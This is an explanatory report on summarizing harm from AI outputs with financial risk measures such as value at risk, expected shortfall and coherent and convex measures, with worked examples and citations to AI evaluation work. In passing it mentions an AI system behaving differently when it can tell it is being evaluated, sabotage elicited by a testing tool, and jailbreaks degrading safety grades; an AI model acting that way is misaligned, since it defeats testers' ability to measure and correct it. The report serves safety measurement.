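# Risk measures for summarizing harm from AI outputs: value at risk, conditional value at risk, spectral measures and worst-case scores

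## From scored outputs to a single number

A risk measure turns a distribution of possible losses into one number. Banks and insurers have used risk measures for decades to decide how much money to hold against large losses. Since 2023, researchers have applied them to language models, with harm in place of financial loss. They score many of a model's outputs for harm, then summarize the scores. Safety reports mostly give the average score or the share of outputs that break a rule. The alternatives from finance (value at risk, conditional value at risk, spectral measures and worst-case scores) focus on the most harmful outputs, and they can change which of two models is judged safer.

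### How a harm distribution arises

A tester first draws prompts from a population of inputs, called the *prompt distribution*, such as a week of real user traffic or a list of requests that experts wrote to provoke harmful answers. The model then answers each prompt. A language model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually sampling each token at random according to probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer on one attempt and a harmful one on the next. A judge, either a person or another language model with grading instructions, gives each answer a *harm score*, where 0 means no harm and larger numbers mean worse harm. The *harm distribution* is how often each score occurs, and it depends on the model, the prompt distribution and the sampling method.

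Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much the sampling step alone can matter. They gave five models with safety training 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public set of test prompts. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0 to 27.1 percent. These percentages count requests, not answers, and for many requests only a small share of the answers were harmful. A tester who looks at one answer per request therefore sees almost none of the harmful answers. The ranking of models can also depend on the number of draws. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful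 answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them beyond 1,000 samples per request.

The choice of prompts matters at least as much. Angell and colleagues also reworded requests, without any hostile trick, and the probability of a harmful answer changed by several orders of magnitude. No real population of users sends only the 313 StrongREJECT requests, so a result on that set describes how the model responds to one kind of user. Applying it to ordinary use requires an assumption about how common such users are. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that current AI testing is often selective and leaves such assumptions undocumented.

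The summary also depends on the judge's scale. The StrongREJECT judge gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so the worst possible answer counts four times as much as the mildest harmful one. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) had three judge models grade eleven models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability, and combined the grades into one score between 0 and 1. Averaged over the worst 5 percent of prompts, most models scored above 0.96, too close together to tell apart, so the paper switched to a logarithmic scale that stretches the top end. Neither scale is the true one. But any average, whether over all outputs or only the worst, treats a score of 10 as ten times as bad as a score of 1, which is justified only if the judge's scores are proportional to harm.

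Ten invented outputs, sorted from harmless to harmful, are enough to fix the remaining vocabulary.

| Prompt | Model's answer | Harm score | Share of outputs with this score or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a letter to a landlord | Correct translation | 0 | 0.6 |
| Lentil soup recipe | Ordinary recipe | 0 | 0.6 |
| Fix a spreadsheet formula | Working formula | 0 | 0.6 |
| Summarize a news story | Fair summary | 0 | 0.6 |
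| Write a phishing email | Refusal | 0 | 0.6 |
| Help with history homework | Sound explanation | 0 | 0.6 |
| Tax deadline | Last year's date | 1 | 0.8 |
| Draft a job reference | A stereotyped remark | 1 | 0.8 |
| Diet advice for a teenager | Encouragement to skip meals | 3 | 0.9 |
| Painkiller dose for a child | The adult dose | 10 | 1.0 |

The last column gives the *cumulative distribution* F, where F(x) is the share of outputs that score at most x. Here F(0) = 0.6 and F(1) = 0.8. The *quantile* at level p is the smallest score x for which F(x) is at least p. The quantile at 0.5, the median, is 0, and the quantile at 0.9 is 3. The quantile at 0.95 is 10, because only 90 percent of the outputs score 3 or less. The *tail* at level p is the worst 1 − p share of the outputs. At level 0.8, the tail is the diet advice and the painkiller dose. Throughout this report, larger scores mean more harm,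 and level 0.95 refers to the worst 5 percent. Some finance texts count gains as positive, which puts their tail on the left.

### The usual summaries

The mean of the ten scores is 1.5. Statistical decision theory equates risk with an average of this kind, the expected loss. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives the standard objection for language models, which is that most generated text is normal, so an average can miss harm that shows up only in the tail.

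A *violation rate*, or more generally an *exceedance rate*, is the share of outputs that fall on the wrong side of a fixed threshold. If any score above 2 counts as a violation, the rate in the table is 20 percent. This measure is appealing because a judge need only decide yes or no for each output, but it ignores how severe the violations are. If the judge had scored the painkiller answer 30 instead of 10, the mean would have risen from 1.5 to 3.5, but the violation rate would still be 20 percent.

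*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but it doesn't specify how to combine them. Most readers would probably assume the mean, which is the sum of each severity multiplied by its probability. A rule that gives severe harms extra weight would also fit the definition. Wisakanto and colleagues borrow their approach from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers estimate how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. For advanced AI, they recommend coarse bands for both, each perhaps a factor of ten wide, because new and rare events have no history from which to compute exact probabilities.

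### How banks moved from quantiles to tail averages

Financial regulators settled on a rule much earlier. In 1980, as Holton (2002) recounts in *History of Value-at-Risk*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began to require securities firms to hold enough capital to cover, with 95 percent confidence, their losses over the 30 days it might take to wind a firm up. That amount is in effect a quantile of the loss distribution. By 1990 J.P. Morgan was reporting such a quantile, called *value at risk*, for the whole bank every day, and in October 1994 it began giving the method away under the name RiskMetrics. The Basel Committee, which sets international capital standards for banks, then let banks use their own models to compute value at risk at the 99th percentile for a ten-day price shock, and required them to hold roughly three times the recent average of that figure in capital (*Overview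 of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks*, 1996). The committee justified the multiplier partly by the "fat tails" of market prices, meaning that extreme moves come more often than a bell curve implies.

A quantile shows where the tail begins but not how far it extends. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) acknowledged that value at risk could not capture tail risk and that the old rules had given banks an incentive to take on such risk. It proposed replacing value at risk with *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the tail, at a level of 97.5 percent. The Basel Committee (2016) adopted the change. In most of the work on language models, the same quantity is called *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). Banking regulators have been slow to implement the new market-risk standards. In October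 2025 the Basel Committee reported that they were in force in nearly 40 percent of its 27 member jurisdictions, and in June 2026 the European Commission decided to postpone its own version for three years from January 2027. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) attributes the delay to competition with American and British banks, not to doubts about expected shortfall.

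### Two models and five verdicts

Suppose a developer must choose between two hypothetical models. In Model A, 8 percent of outputs have harm 1, such as a mildly insulting remark, and the rest have harm 0. In Model B, 0.1 percent of outputs have harm 50, such as medical instructions that could put someone in hospital, and the rest have harm 0. The table gives five summaries of each model's harm. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level 0.95 is the average harm over the worst 5 percent of outputs, and at level 0.99 it is the average over the worst 1 percent. The full definition of each measure and the arithmetic come later.

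| Summary | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.08 | 0.05 | B |
| Share of outputs with any harm | 8% | 0.1% | B |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| CVaR at 0.99 | 1 | 5 | A |
| Maximum | 1 | 50 | A |

The models are the same in every row. Either one can have the higher violation rate, depending on the threshold. If only scores above 10 count as violations, Model A's rate drops to zero and Model B's stays at 0.1 percent. A developer also can't dismiss Model B's harm as too rare to matter. Angell and colleagues point out that at a million queries a day, a harm with a probability of one in a million occurs about once a day on average. At that volume, Model A would produce 80,000 small harms a day and Model B 1,000 large ones. Which is worse depends on what the harms are and who bears them, and using any row of the table means assuming an answer.

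Real models can swap places in the same way, though so far less dramatically. In the results of Abhishek and colleagues, on the logarithmic scale, Claude-3.5-Sonnet had a slightly lower mean than Gemini-1.5-Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher CVaR at 0.95 (3.782 against 3.499). They take such cases as evidence that averages hide the worst failures, but their data support this only weakly. The worst 5 percent of 901 prompts is about 45 prompts, and when the researchers resampled the prompts to see how far CVaR might vary by chance, they could not separate some neighbouring models. This is also the only swap in their table, and the other nine models rank in the same order by mean and by CVaR. They write that the models lie much further apart in the tail than on average, which is true of the absolute gaps but not of the ratios. The highest mean is almost fourteen times the lowest, while the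 highest CVaR is about five times the lowest. The results suggest that, among these models and on these prompts, those with worse averages mostly had worse tails too. The tail still matters, because a model like B would look excellent on the mean.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* treats the mean, value at risk and CVaR as weighted averages of quantiles. The mean weights every quantile equally, value at risk puts all the weight on the quantile at the chosen level, and CVaR spreads the weight evenly over the quantiles above that level. Choosing a measure therefore means choosing the weights.

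Risk measures differ in which axioms they satisfy, how much data they need and what attitude to risk they imply. The axioms are simple requirements for any sensible measure, for instance that the risk of two harms added together should not exceed the sum of their separate risks. The amount of data matters because a test of a few hundred outputs will usually contain none of Model B's harmful ones, so every number in its column comes out as zero. As for attitude to risk, someone who uses the mean treats fifty outputs of harm 1 as exactly as bad as one output of harm 50, while someone who uses the maximum would accept any number of small harms to avoid a single large one.

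## The axioms of coherence, tested on AI harm

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four axioms for measures of financial risk and called a measure *coherent* if it satisfies all of them. Anyone who accepts all four axioms has to choose from a particular family of measures. Whether an AI developer should accept them depends on whether they are true of harm.

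The formulas below are for losses. A *case* is one prompt with one sampled answer. X is the list of harm scores for all cases, Y is a second list of scores for the same cases (from another model or for another kind of harm), and ρ(X) is the single number the risk measure gives for X.

| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If X ≤ Y in every case, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) | A model that does at least as much harm in every case is at least as risky |
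| Translation invariance | ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for any constant c | Adding harm c to every case raises the risk by exactly c |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for any λ ≥ 0 | Ten times the harm in every case is ten times the risk |
| Subadditivity | ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) | The risk of two harms added together is at most the sum of their separate risks |

The mean satisfies all four axioms, with equality in subadditivity. The maximum also satisfies all four, and it is subadditive because the worst total can't exceed the worst X plus the worst Y. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of scores around their mean, fails two. A model that scored 50 for harm on every output would have a standard deviation of 0, against 0.27 for Model A, which breaks monotonicity. Adding the same harm to every output leaves the standard deviation unchanged, which breaks translation invariance.

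A common fix is to add the standard deviation to the mean. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, points out that the sum still fails monotonicity. Suppose a model does harm 1 on every output, so its mean plus standard deviation is 1 + 0 = 1. An update then makes a tenth of the outputs harmless. The mean falls to 0.9 and the standard deviation rises to 0.3, so the measured risk goes up to 1.2, although no output got worse. This happens because unusually harmless outputs also raise the standard deviation. Replacing it with the *semi-deviation*, which uses only the deviations above the mean, removes the problem and gives 0.995 for the updated model.

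The exceedance rate, common in safety reports, satisfies only monotonicity. Suppose the threshold is 2 and every output of a model has harm 1.5, so the rate is 0. Adding another 1.5 to each output doubles its harm and raises the rate to 1. Translation invariance would require the rate to rise by 1.5, while homogeneity would require it to stay at 0 and subadditivity would require it to be at most 0. The rate is a good measure of how often violations occur, but it doesn't measure the amount of harm.

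Rockafellar notes that any weighted average of coherent measures is coherent, and so is the largest of several. *TRACER* (2026), a method for scoring the runs of AI agents, relies on this when it mixes the average over the worst part of a run with the single worst score. Its proof uses the largest absolute value, which would rate a score of −5 as worse than 0, so its coherence theorem is false for arbitrary numbers. The theorem does hold for scores that are never negative, such as harm scores.

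### Reweighting the test cases

Together, the four axioms leave room for only one kind of formula. When there are finitely many cases, a measure is coherent exactly if it can be written as

ρ(X) = the maximum of E_Q[X] over all Q in a fixed set 𝒬.

Each Q is a *reweighting* of the cases, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1, and E_Q[X] is the average harm under those weights. The set 𝒬 has to be the same for every X. A coherent measure is therefore the largest average harm over the alternative populations in 𝒬. For the mean, 𝒬 contains only the original probabilities. For the maximum, it contains every possible reweighting, including the one that puts all the weight on the most harmful case. Conditional value at risk lies between them because its 𝒬 limits how much the weight of any case can grow. Mathematicians call the formula the *dual representation*.

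The short direction of the proof shows that a maximum of averages is coherent. It is monotone, moves with an added constant and scales with the scores because each average has these properties. It is subadditive because X + Y must be averaged under a single reweighting, whereas X and Y taken separately can each have their own worst one. The other direction starts from a coherent ρ and collects every reweighting whose average of X does not exceed ρ(X) for any X. By the theorem, the largest of these averages always equals ρ(X).

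The ten invented outputs from the previous section have a mean harm of 1.5 under equal weights. Suppose the developer thinks the model might also be used in an office assistant or a family health app. In the office assistant, the letter, the spreadsheet, the news summary, the phishing request and the job reference each make up a fifth of the traffic, so the expected harm is 0.2. In the health app, the diet and painkiller questions make up a quarter each and the other eight prompts share the remaining half equally, so the expected harm is 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.0625 × (1 + 1) = 3.375. Taking the largest of the three averages is a coherent measure of harm, and for this model it gives 3.375.

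This matters for AI testing because the mix of prompts in deployment rarely matches the mix in the test. If the real mix is one of the three populations, or any blend of them, the expected harm in deployment is at most 3.375. The test mean gives no such bound for other mixes, because its set contains only the test mix. Model B's mean would rise from 0.05 to 5 if the prompts that trigger its harm were a hundred times as common in deployment, while no reweighting can raise Model A's mean above 1.

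The guarantee assumes that only the frequency of each case changes. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) makes this explicit in its version of the theorem: a reweighting can't put weight on a case that originally had no probability. A jailbreak that nobody tried in testing is such a case, so no coherent measure computed from the test results, however cautious, allows for it. The guarantee also assumes that the model answers a given prompt in deployment as it did in the test. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), a preliminary monograph, the Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee doubt both assumptions for AI agents. Attackers adapt, so past attacks put no bound on future ones, and a system that can tell it is being evaluated may behave differently when it isn't.

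### Harm with no reserve behind it

Monotonicity is hard to dispute for harm. If one model does at least as much harm as another on every prompt, no summary should rank the first as safer. Translation invariance is less obvious, because the usual argument for it is about money.

In finance, Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, define ρ(X) as the smallest amount of money that a bank must add to a position to make it acceptable to a supervisor. Translation invariance follows, because if every outcome gets worse by a million, the bank needs exactly a million more. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes a robot's owner deposit ρ(X) before switching it on, to pay for any damage it causes. They begin by assuming that all costs are in money.

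A developer can hold money against refunds and lawsuits, but no reserve can undo an injury or a leaked medical record. Nagaraj and Lee make this the main reason why bank capital has no analogue for AI agents. An operator instead has containment, such as human review, the ability to roll actions back, and limits on what an agent can reach. Containment blocks some fraction of harmful actions rather than subtracting a fixed amount of harm, and each further unit helps less. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the first units of review capacity removed about $4,056 of tail loss each and the last about $589.

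The simulation also shows that a buffer is poorly suited to irreversible harm. With review alone, the probability of a catastrophic action was about 0.00066 per session, which at a million sessions a year means about 660 irreversible events. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the operator has to make such actions impossible in advance. Their parameters are invented, and their theorem that no amount of review can replace prevention assumes that review can't intercept the irreversible action. Regardless of those parameters and that assumption, a small probability per session leads to many expected events over enough sessions.

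Does translation invariance fall along with the reserve? Not necessarily, because there is a second route to it. Rockafellar starts from the much weaker requirement that a constant harm c has risk c, and derives translation invariance from that and convexity, a property that every coherent measure has. With subadditivity, the argument takes two lines:

ρ(X + c) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(c) = ρ(X) + c

ρ(X) = ρ((X + c) − c) ≤ ρ(X + c) + ρ(−c) = ρ(X + c) − c

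No capital appears anywhere. The axiom amounts to fixing the unit, so that a model whose every output has harm 3 has risk 3.

But the second line uses −c, a negative harm, so the derivation fails on a scale that starts at 0, and translation invariance has to be assumed separately. For example, on scores of 0 or more, the root mean square (square the scores, average them, take the square root) is monotone, positively homogeneous and subadditive, and it gives 3 to the model that always does harm 3, but it isn't translation invariant. It is 0.28 for Model A, and adding harm 1 to every output raises it to 1.11 instead of 1.28. Preferring the root mean square isn't a mistake about harm. Translation invariance is still a reasonable choice because it is convenient and gives a clear unit, but these reasons are weaker than the ones for using it in banking.

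### Ten times the harm

Positive homogeneity can be read as an innocuous claim about units or as a substantive claim about harms that actually become ten times as large. On the first reading, if a judge relabels a 0–1 scale as a 0–100 scale, every score is multiplied by a hundred but the harms stay the same, so the risk should be multiplied by a hundred too. Majumdar and Pavone defend the axiom this way.

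Researchers in finance objected to the substantive reading early. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, argued that risk can grow faster than the size of a position. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) gives the usual reason, which is that the holder of a very large position may not find enough buyers when it has to sell. Föllmer and Weber add that under a coherent measure, an acceptable position stays acceptable at any multiple of its size, which they call "questionable from a financial point of view".

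*Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage* (2022) examines what positive homogeneity means for investors. If a portfolio with a positive expected return has measured risk of zero or less, an investor can scale it up without limit, and the measured risk stays at or below zero while the possible losses grow. A regulator who imposes a positively homogeneous measure can't rule out such portfolios in advance, unless the measure is as strict as the worst case. Harm scores are never negative, so a pure harm measure can't fall below zero and this problem doesn't arise. It could arise for a developer who subtracts an output's benefits from its harms, because a model whose net risk is acceptable at small stakes would then be acceptable at any stakes.

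Positive homogeneity is doubtful near catastrophe for a different reason. An accident that kills ten people may be ten times as bad as one that kills one, but an accident that destroys a whole society is arguably more than proportionally worse, since nobody is left to recover or to help. One can either drop the axiom or keep it and give such events a much higher harm score, though Majumdar and Pavone warn that shaping the scores to get a desired attitude to risk can turn into "cost function hacking".

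*Convex risk measures* do without it. They keep monotonicity and translation invariance, and replace the other two axioms with a single condition. For any λ between 0 and 1,

ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y).

The risk of a blend is at most the same blend of the risks. Every coherent measure is convex, and a convex measure is coherent if it is also positively homogeneous. The dual representation changes only by a penalty:

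ρ(X) = the maximum of E_Q[X] − α(Q) over all reweightings Q.

The penalty α(Q) sets how far to discount each alternative population. In the coherent case α is either zero or infinite, so each population counts in full or not at all. Föllmer and Weber interpret the penalty as a judgement of how seriously to take each probabilistic model. Nagaraj and Lee propose another interpretation for AI agents, in which an attacker chooses the population and α(Q) measures the resources the attacker needs to produce it. The most worrying reweighting is then the one that does the most harm for the resources used, which may be a broad, moderate shift rather than the most extreme attack.

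The standard example of a convex measure that isn't coherent is the *entropic* risk measure, (1/θ) × ln E[exp(θX)], where θ > 0 sets the aversion to large harms. With θ = 0.1, Model A has risk 0.084 and Model B 1.38. If every harm were ten times larger, positive homogeneity would require risks of 0.84 and 13.8, but the entropic measure gives 1.29 and 431. Someone worried about catastrophe might want risk to grow faster than harm in this way.

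The drawback is that θ is tied to the unit of harm, so the choice of scale can change which model is judged safer. Dividing both models' scores by a hundred while leaving θ at 0.1 makes Model B come out safer (0.0005 against 0.0008), although the outputs are the same. θ has no meaning until someone defines one unit of harm. Few AI harm scales are fixed that firmly, so for most current tests positive homogeneity is the safer assumption, even though it may be false at the extremes.

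### When harms add and when they don't

Subadditivity is useful for a team that tests different kinds of harm separately. If the team uses a subadditive measure for the risk of privacy harm and the risk of bad medical advice, and the two harms in any output add, the risk of the total harm is at most the sum of the two risks. Value at risk is not subadditive, so it can be low for each kind of harm but high for the total.

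In finance, risk measures give credit for spreading risk because gains on one position offset losses on another, or because one reserve covers both. Harm scores have no gains and no shared reserve. Suppose 5 percent of outputs do privacy harm of 10, and a different 5 percent do medical harm of 10. The average over the worst 5 percent of outputs is 10 for privacy, 10 for medicine, and still 10 for both together. This satisfies subadditivity, which only requires the combined score to be no more than 20, the sum of the separate scores. But twice as many people are harmed as by either type of harm alone, and the mean doubles from 0.5 to 1. Subadditivity allows the tail average to ignore the second group of victims but doesn't require it to, since the mean is subadditive too. A developer who cites subadditivity as a virtue is therefore claiming only that the measure doesn't overcount harm.

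Insurers have made a related complaint. *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* shows that when a rule lets two merging firms hold less capital than they held separately, the risk that losses exceed the capital can go up. This objection largely disappears for harms with no capital held against them.

The sum in the axiom must also equal the total harm. Suppose one answer recommends a sleeping tablet and another approves a few drinks. Each might have harm 1 on its own, but a user who follows both might die. The total harm is X + Y + Z, where X and Y are the harms of the separate answers and Z is the extra harm of the combination. Subadditivity then gives ρ(X + Y + Z) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) + ρ(Z), but this doesn't help a tester who scores each answer separately and never measures Z.

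Such interactions are routine in systems of several AI agents. Nagaraj and Lee model agents whose harmful actions make other agents more likely to act harmfully. The total harm is then "a fixed point rather than a sum", because each agent's harm depends on everyone else's. Factors can also interact within a single agent. Nagaraj and Lee write expected harm as the probability of a harmful action times its severity times its reach. An attack raises all three at once, so in their simulation the expected loss per session was $1,775, while multiplying the three separate averages gave $838. None of the four axioms bounds such a product.

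Splitting traffic between models isn't addition either. An investor who holds half of one asset and half of another gets the average of the two outcomes in each case, but a service that sends each prompt at random to Model A or Model B gets the full harm of whichever model answers. Models A and B both have a CVaR of 1 at level 0.95. The mixed service has harm 50 on 0.05 percent of outputs and harm 1 on 4 percent, so its CVaR is (0.025 + 0.04) / 0.05 = 1.3. It is riskier by this measure than either model alone. This doesn't contradict subadditivity or convexity, because both concern scores added within a case.

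### Failing together

Law invariance is another common axiom. A measure is *law-invariant* if it gives the same number to any two sets of scores with the same distribution. All five summaries of Models A and B are law-invariant, since they can all be computed from the share of outputs at each harm level.

The measure built from three populations isn't law invariant. If we swap the scores of the painkiller answer and the soup recipe, the harm distribution is unchanged, but the worst expected harm falls from 3.375 to 1.5, because few users of the health app ask about soup. Law invariance lets a tester work without knowing who the users will be, but the resulting number leaves out which prompts cause the harm and who asks them, unless the harm scores already reflect this. A developer who knows something about the deployment therefore has a good reason to give up the axiom.

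*Comonotonic additivity* applies to harms that always rise and fall together. X and Y are comonotonic if no two cases exist in which X is higher in the first and Y is higher in the second. For such pairs the axiom requires ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so combining the harms doesn't reduce the measured risk. The harms from two assistants built on the same model are nearly comonotonic if the assistants fail on the same prompts in the same way. Running both gives no protection against the failure of either, so the measured risk should be the sum of their separate risks. The mean, the maximum and CVaR satisfy the axiom. The mean plus semi-deviation doesn't, although it is coherent.

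Nagaraj and Lee simulated how much diversification helps when agents share a model. A single agent needed $2,245 of cover against its 99 percent tail. In a fleet of 256 agents, the cover needed per agent fell to $153 if the agents were independent, but only to $782 if they shared a base model. That is still about two-thirds less than a single agent needed, whereas fully comonotonic agents would have needed $2,245 each. Nagaraj and Lee therefore overstate their result when they describe the shared fleet as earning essentially no credit for diversification. The credit is limited because adding more agents does not remove the failures they all have in common.

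### From robots to harms without a common unit

Majumdar and Pavone applied the axioms to robotics, adding law invariance and comonotonic additivity to the original four. Engineers had mostly used the expected cost or the worst case, but minimizing the worst case can make a robot too cautious to be useful. A self-driving car whose only goal is never to crash would stay parked. The mean plus the variance was also popular, and Majumdar and Pavone showed its flaw with an example of four equally likely conditions. One controller costs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another costs 2, 2, 3 and 4. The second is never better, but a robot using this measure would pick it because it has the lower score, 3.44 against 3.75. (Their table also wrongly lists the measure as lacking translation invariance. Adding a constant to every cost raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged.) They recommended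 the measures that satisfy all six axioms, known as spectral or distortion measures.

They had their own doubts about subadditivity. A humanoid robot may have one cost for leaning over and another for looking away from its target, but it can't do one task without the other, so it is unclear what the separate risks would mean. This worry is smaller for AI outputs, because a judge can score an answer's bias and factual errors separately even though the model produced them together.

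Robotics has since adopted the measures more readily than the argument for them. In their survey of planning, control and verification, Akella and colleagues use costs such as the negative of a robot's distance from the nearest obstacle, which can't be deposited with a certification agency as money could be. They still include the four axioms, for their mathematical convenience and intuitive appeal.

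Negative distance at least has a single scale, but Nagaraj and Lee object that harm from AI agents does not. In one session an agent might expose customer records, send money to the wrong account and break a regulation, and no defensible exchange rate converts one of these harms into another. Fixing a rate, they argue, only hides a value judgement in a constant. On this view harm is a vector, a list of numbers in different units, and the axioms don't apply until someone has turned the list into one score. Tests with a single combined score, such as SHARP, make that conversion before any risk measure is applied.

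They measure each dimension separately. An operator sets one limit on expected shortfall for money, another for data exposure and another for breaches of rules, and caps the probability of an irreversible catastrophe. A deployment is acceptable only if it meets every limit. Expected shortfall is still coherent within each dimension, so the theory carries over. Their measure for the deployment as a whole is the set of containment arrangements that would make it acceptable, rather than a single number. This set-valued measure satisfies monotonicity but fails translation invariance for the reasons given above. They drop positive homogeneity because human oversight gets overloaded as a deployment grows.

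Setting a separate limit for each kind of harm only partly answers the objection. Choosing how much data exposure to tolerate relative to financial loss is still a value judgement, though a more visible one, and Nagaraj and Lee assign each limit to the department responsible for it. Separate limits also can't rank two models when each is better in a different dimension, which is a problem for a developer who must choose one. Nor do they show whether the harms occur together. A model whose leaks, losses and breaches occur in different sessions can have the same figures in every dimension as one whose leaks, losses and breaches all affect the same few customers.

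## The threshold measure: value at risk

Banks adopted value at risk (VaR) before any other tail measure, and AI developers already use it under another name, because a cap on a model's violation rate is a limit on its VaR. VaR at level α is simply the quantile at that level:

VaR_α(X) = the smallest x for which F(x) ≥ α.

Model A has a VaR of 0 at level 0.9 and 1 at level 0.95, because 92 percent of its outputs are harmless. Model B has a VaR of 0 at every level up to 0.999.

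VaR at level 0.95 is the least that goes wrong in the worst 5 percent of cases, as Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori point out in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*. People often mistakenly describe it as the most that can go wrong in those cases.

### An exceedance rate read backwards

An exceedance rate starts from a harm score and gives a share of outputs. VaR starts from a share of outputs and gives a harm score. The two are connected by a simple rule:

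VaR_α(X) ≤ t exactly when P(X > t) ≤ 1 − α.

VaR at level α is at most t exactly when no more than 1 − α of outputs score above t. If no more than 1 − α score above t, then at least α score t or less, so VaR, the smallest score with that property, can't be greater than t. Conversely, if VaR is at most t, then at least α of outputs score no more than VaR, and so no more than t. Among the ten invented outputs, 20 percent score above 2, so VaR is at most 2 at level 0.8 and greater than 2 at any higher level.

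Bloom, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), uses one model to generate scenarios meant to provoke a chosen behavior, such as sabotage. A judge model then scores each resulting conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appeared. The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. If the scores are whole numbers, requiring an elicitation rate of at most 5 percent is the same as requiring a VaR of at most 6 at level 0.95.

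The industry consortium MLCommons grades models in a similar way in its AILuminate safety benchmark. The top grade, "Excellent", requires that fewer than 0.1 percent of responses violate the benchmark's rules. If a violation scores 1 and any other response 0, every "Excellent" model has a VaR of 0 at level 0.999. The lower grades compare a model with a reference system, and "Very Good" requires less than half as many violations as the reference. This is also a VaR limit, but its level depends on the reference. If the reference violates the rules in 4 percent of responses, "Very Good" implies a VaR of 0 at level 0.98, and if it does so in 10 percent, only at level 0.95. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several frontier models earned "Very Good" or "Good" under standard use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreak attempts. A VaR limit, like any other summary,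 therefore holds only for a stated prompt distribution.

A single exceedance rate gives one point on the harm distribution. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends that evaluators who use judge models report the rates for a series of thresholds, along with the full distribution of scores. The rates at every threshold determine VaR at every level.

### Two safe deployments that are unsafe together

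VaR satisfies three of the four coherence axioms (monotonicity, translation invariance and positive homogeneity) but fails the fourth, subadditivity. It is also law-invariant and comonotonically additive (Tasche 2002, *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*).

Suppose a company runs a customer-service assistant and a coding assistant, and each case is a day rather than an output. On any day, each assistant has a 4 percent chance of causing a harm of 10, independently of the other, and otherwise causes none. Each is harmless on 96 percent of days, so each has a VaR of 0 at level 0.95. The total harm is distributed as follows.

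| Total harm in a day | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16% |
| 10 | 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 7.68% |
| 20 | 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% |

Only 92.16 percent of days are harmless, which is less than 95 percent, so the VaR of the total is 10. Subadditivity would require it to be at most 0, the sum of the individual VaRs.

The same thing can happen within one model when a team tests each kind of harm separately. If ten categories of harm each affect a different 4 percent of outputs, VaR at level 0.95 is 0 in every category, although 40 percent of all outputs are harmful. A team that reported only the ten VaR figures would make the model look harmless.

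Acerbi and colleagues illustrate the failure with two bonds that never default together. At the 5 percent level, the VaR of each bond is 8.9, but the VaR of the pair is 27.8. An investor minimizing VaR would put everything into one bond, although diversification is the usual way to reduce risk. Tasche adds that a firm can benefit from the failure by splitting itself in two. An AI operator would have a similar incentive under a rule that VaR at level 0.95 must be 0. A service with a 7.84 percent daily chance of harm would break the rule, but two halves with a 4 percent chance each would comply, and users would be no safer.

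Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, think critics make too much of VaR's failures of subadditivity. They say that a standard textbook counterexample disappears at levels above 0.98, and they cite research showing that VaR is subadditive far enough into the tail for most asset returns. Tasche gives an exception in which two independent losses each have a VaR of 98 at level 0.99, but their sum has a VaR of about 203. The tails of these losses are so heavy that the average loss is infinite.

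This defence is weaker for AI harm. Raising the level to 0.98 removes the failure in the two-assistant example, since VaR becomes 10 for each assistant and for the total. But if each assistant had a 0.8 percent daily chance of harm, the failure would return at level 0.99, because the chance that at least one of them causes harm is about 1.6 percent. The failure occurs whenever the separate rates of harm are below 1 − α and the combined rate is above it. This is an ordinary situation for an AI model, even when average harm is finite, because harm scores are mostly 0 with occasional jumps, whereas asset returns vary smoothly.

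Kou and Peng also question whether subadditivity is desirable. They point out that splitting a bank can stop losses in one unit from bankrupting the others. This benefit is smaller for AI harm, because separating two assistants may keep a fault in one from spreading to the other but doesn't help the people either one harms.

### What happens above the threshold

If Model B's rare harm becomes ten times worse, 500 instead of 50, its mean rises from 0.05 to 0.5, but its VaR at level 0.99 stays at 0. Acerbi and colleagues describe the same problem with two portfolios. In the worst 5 percent of cases, one always loses 100 euros and the other can lose any amount from 100 euros up, but both have a VaR of 100 euros.

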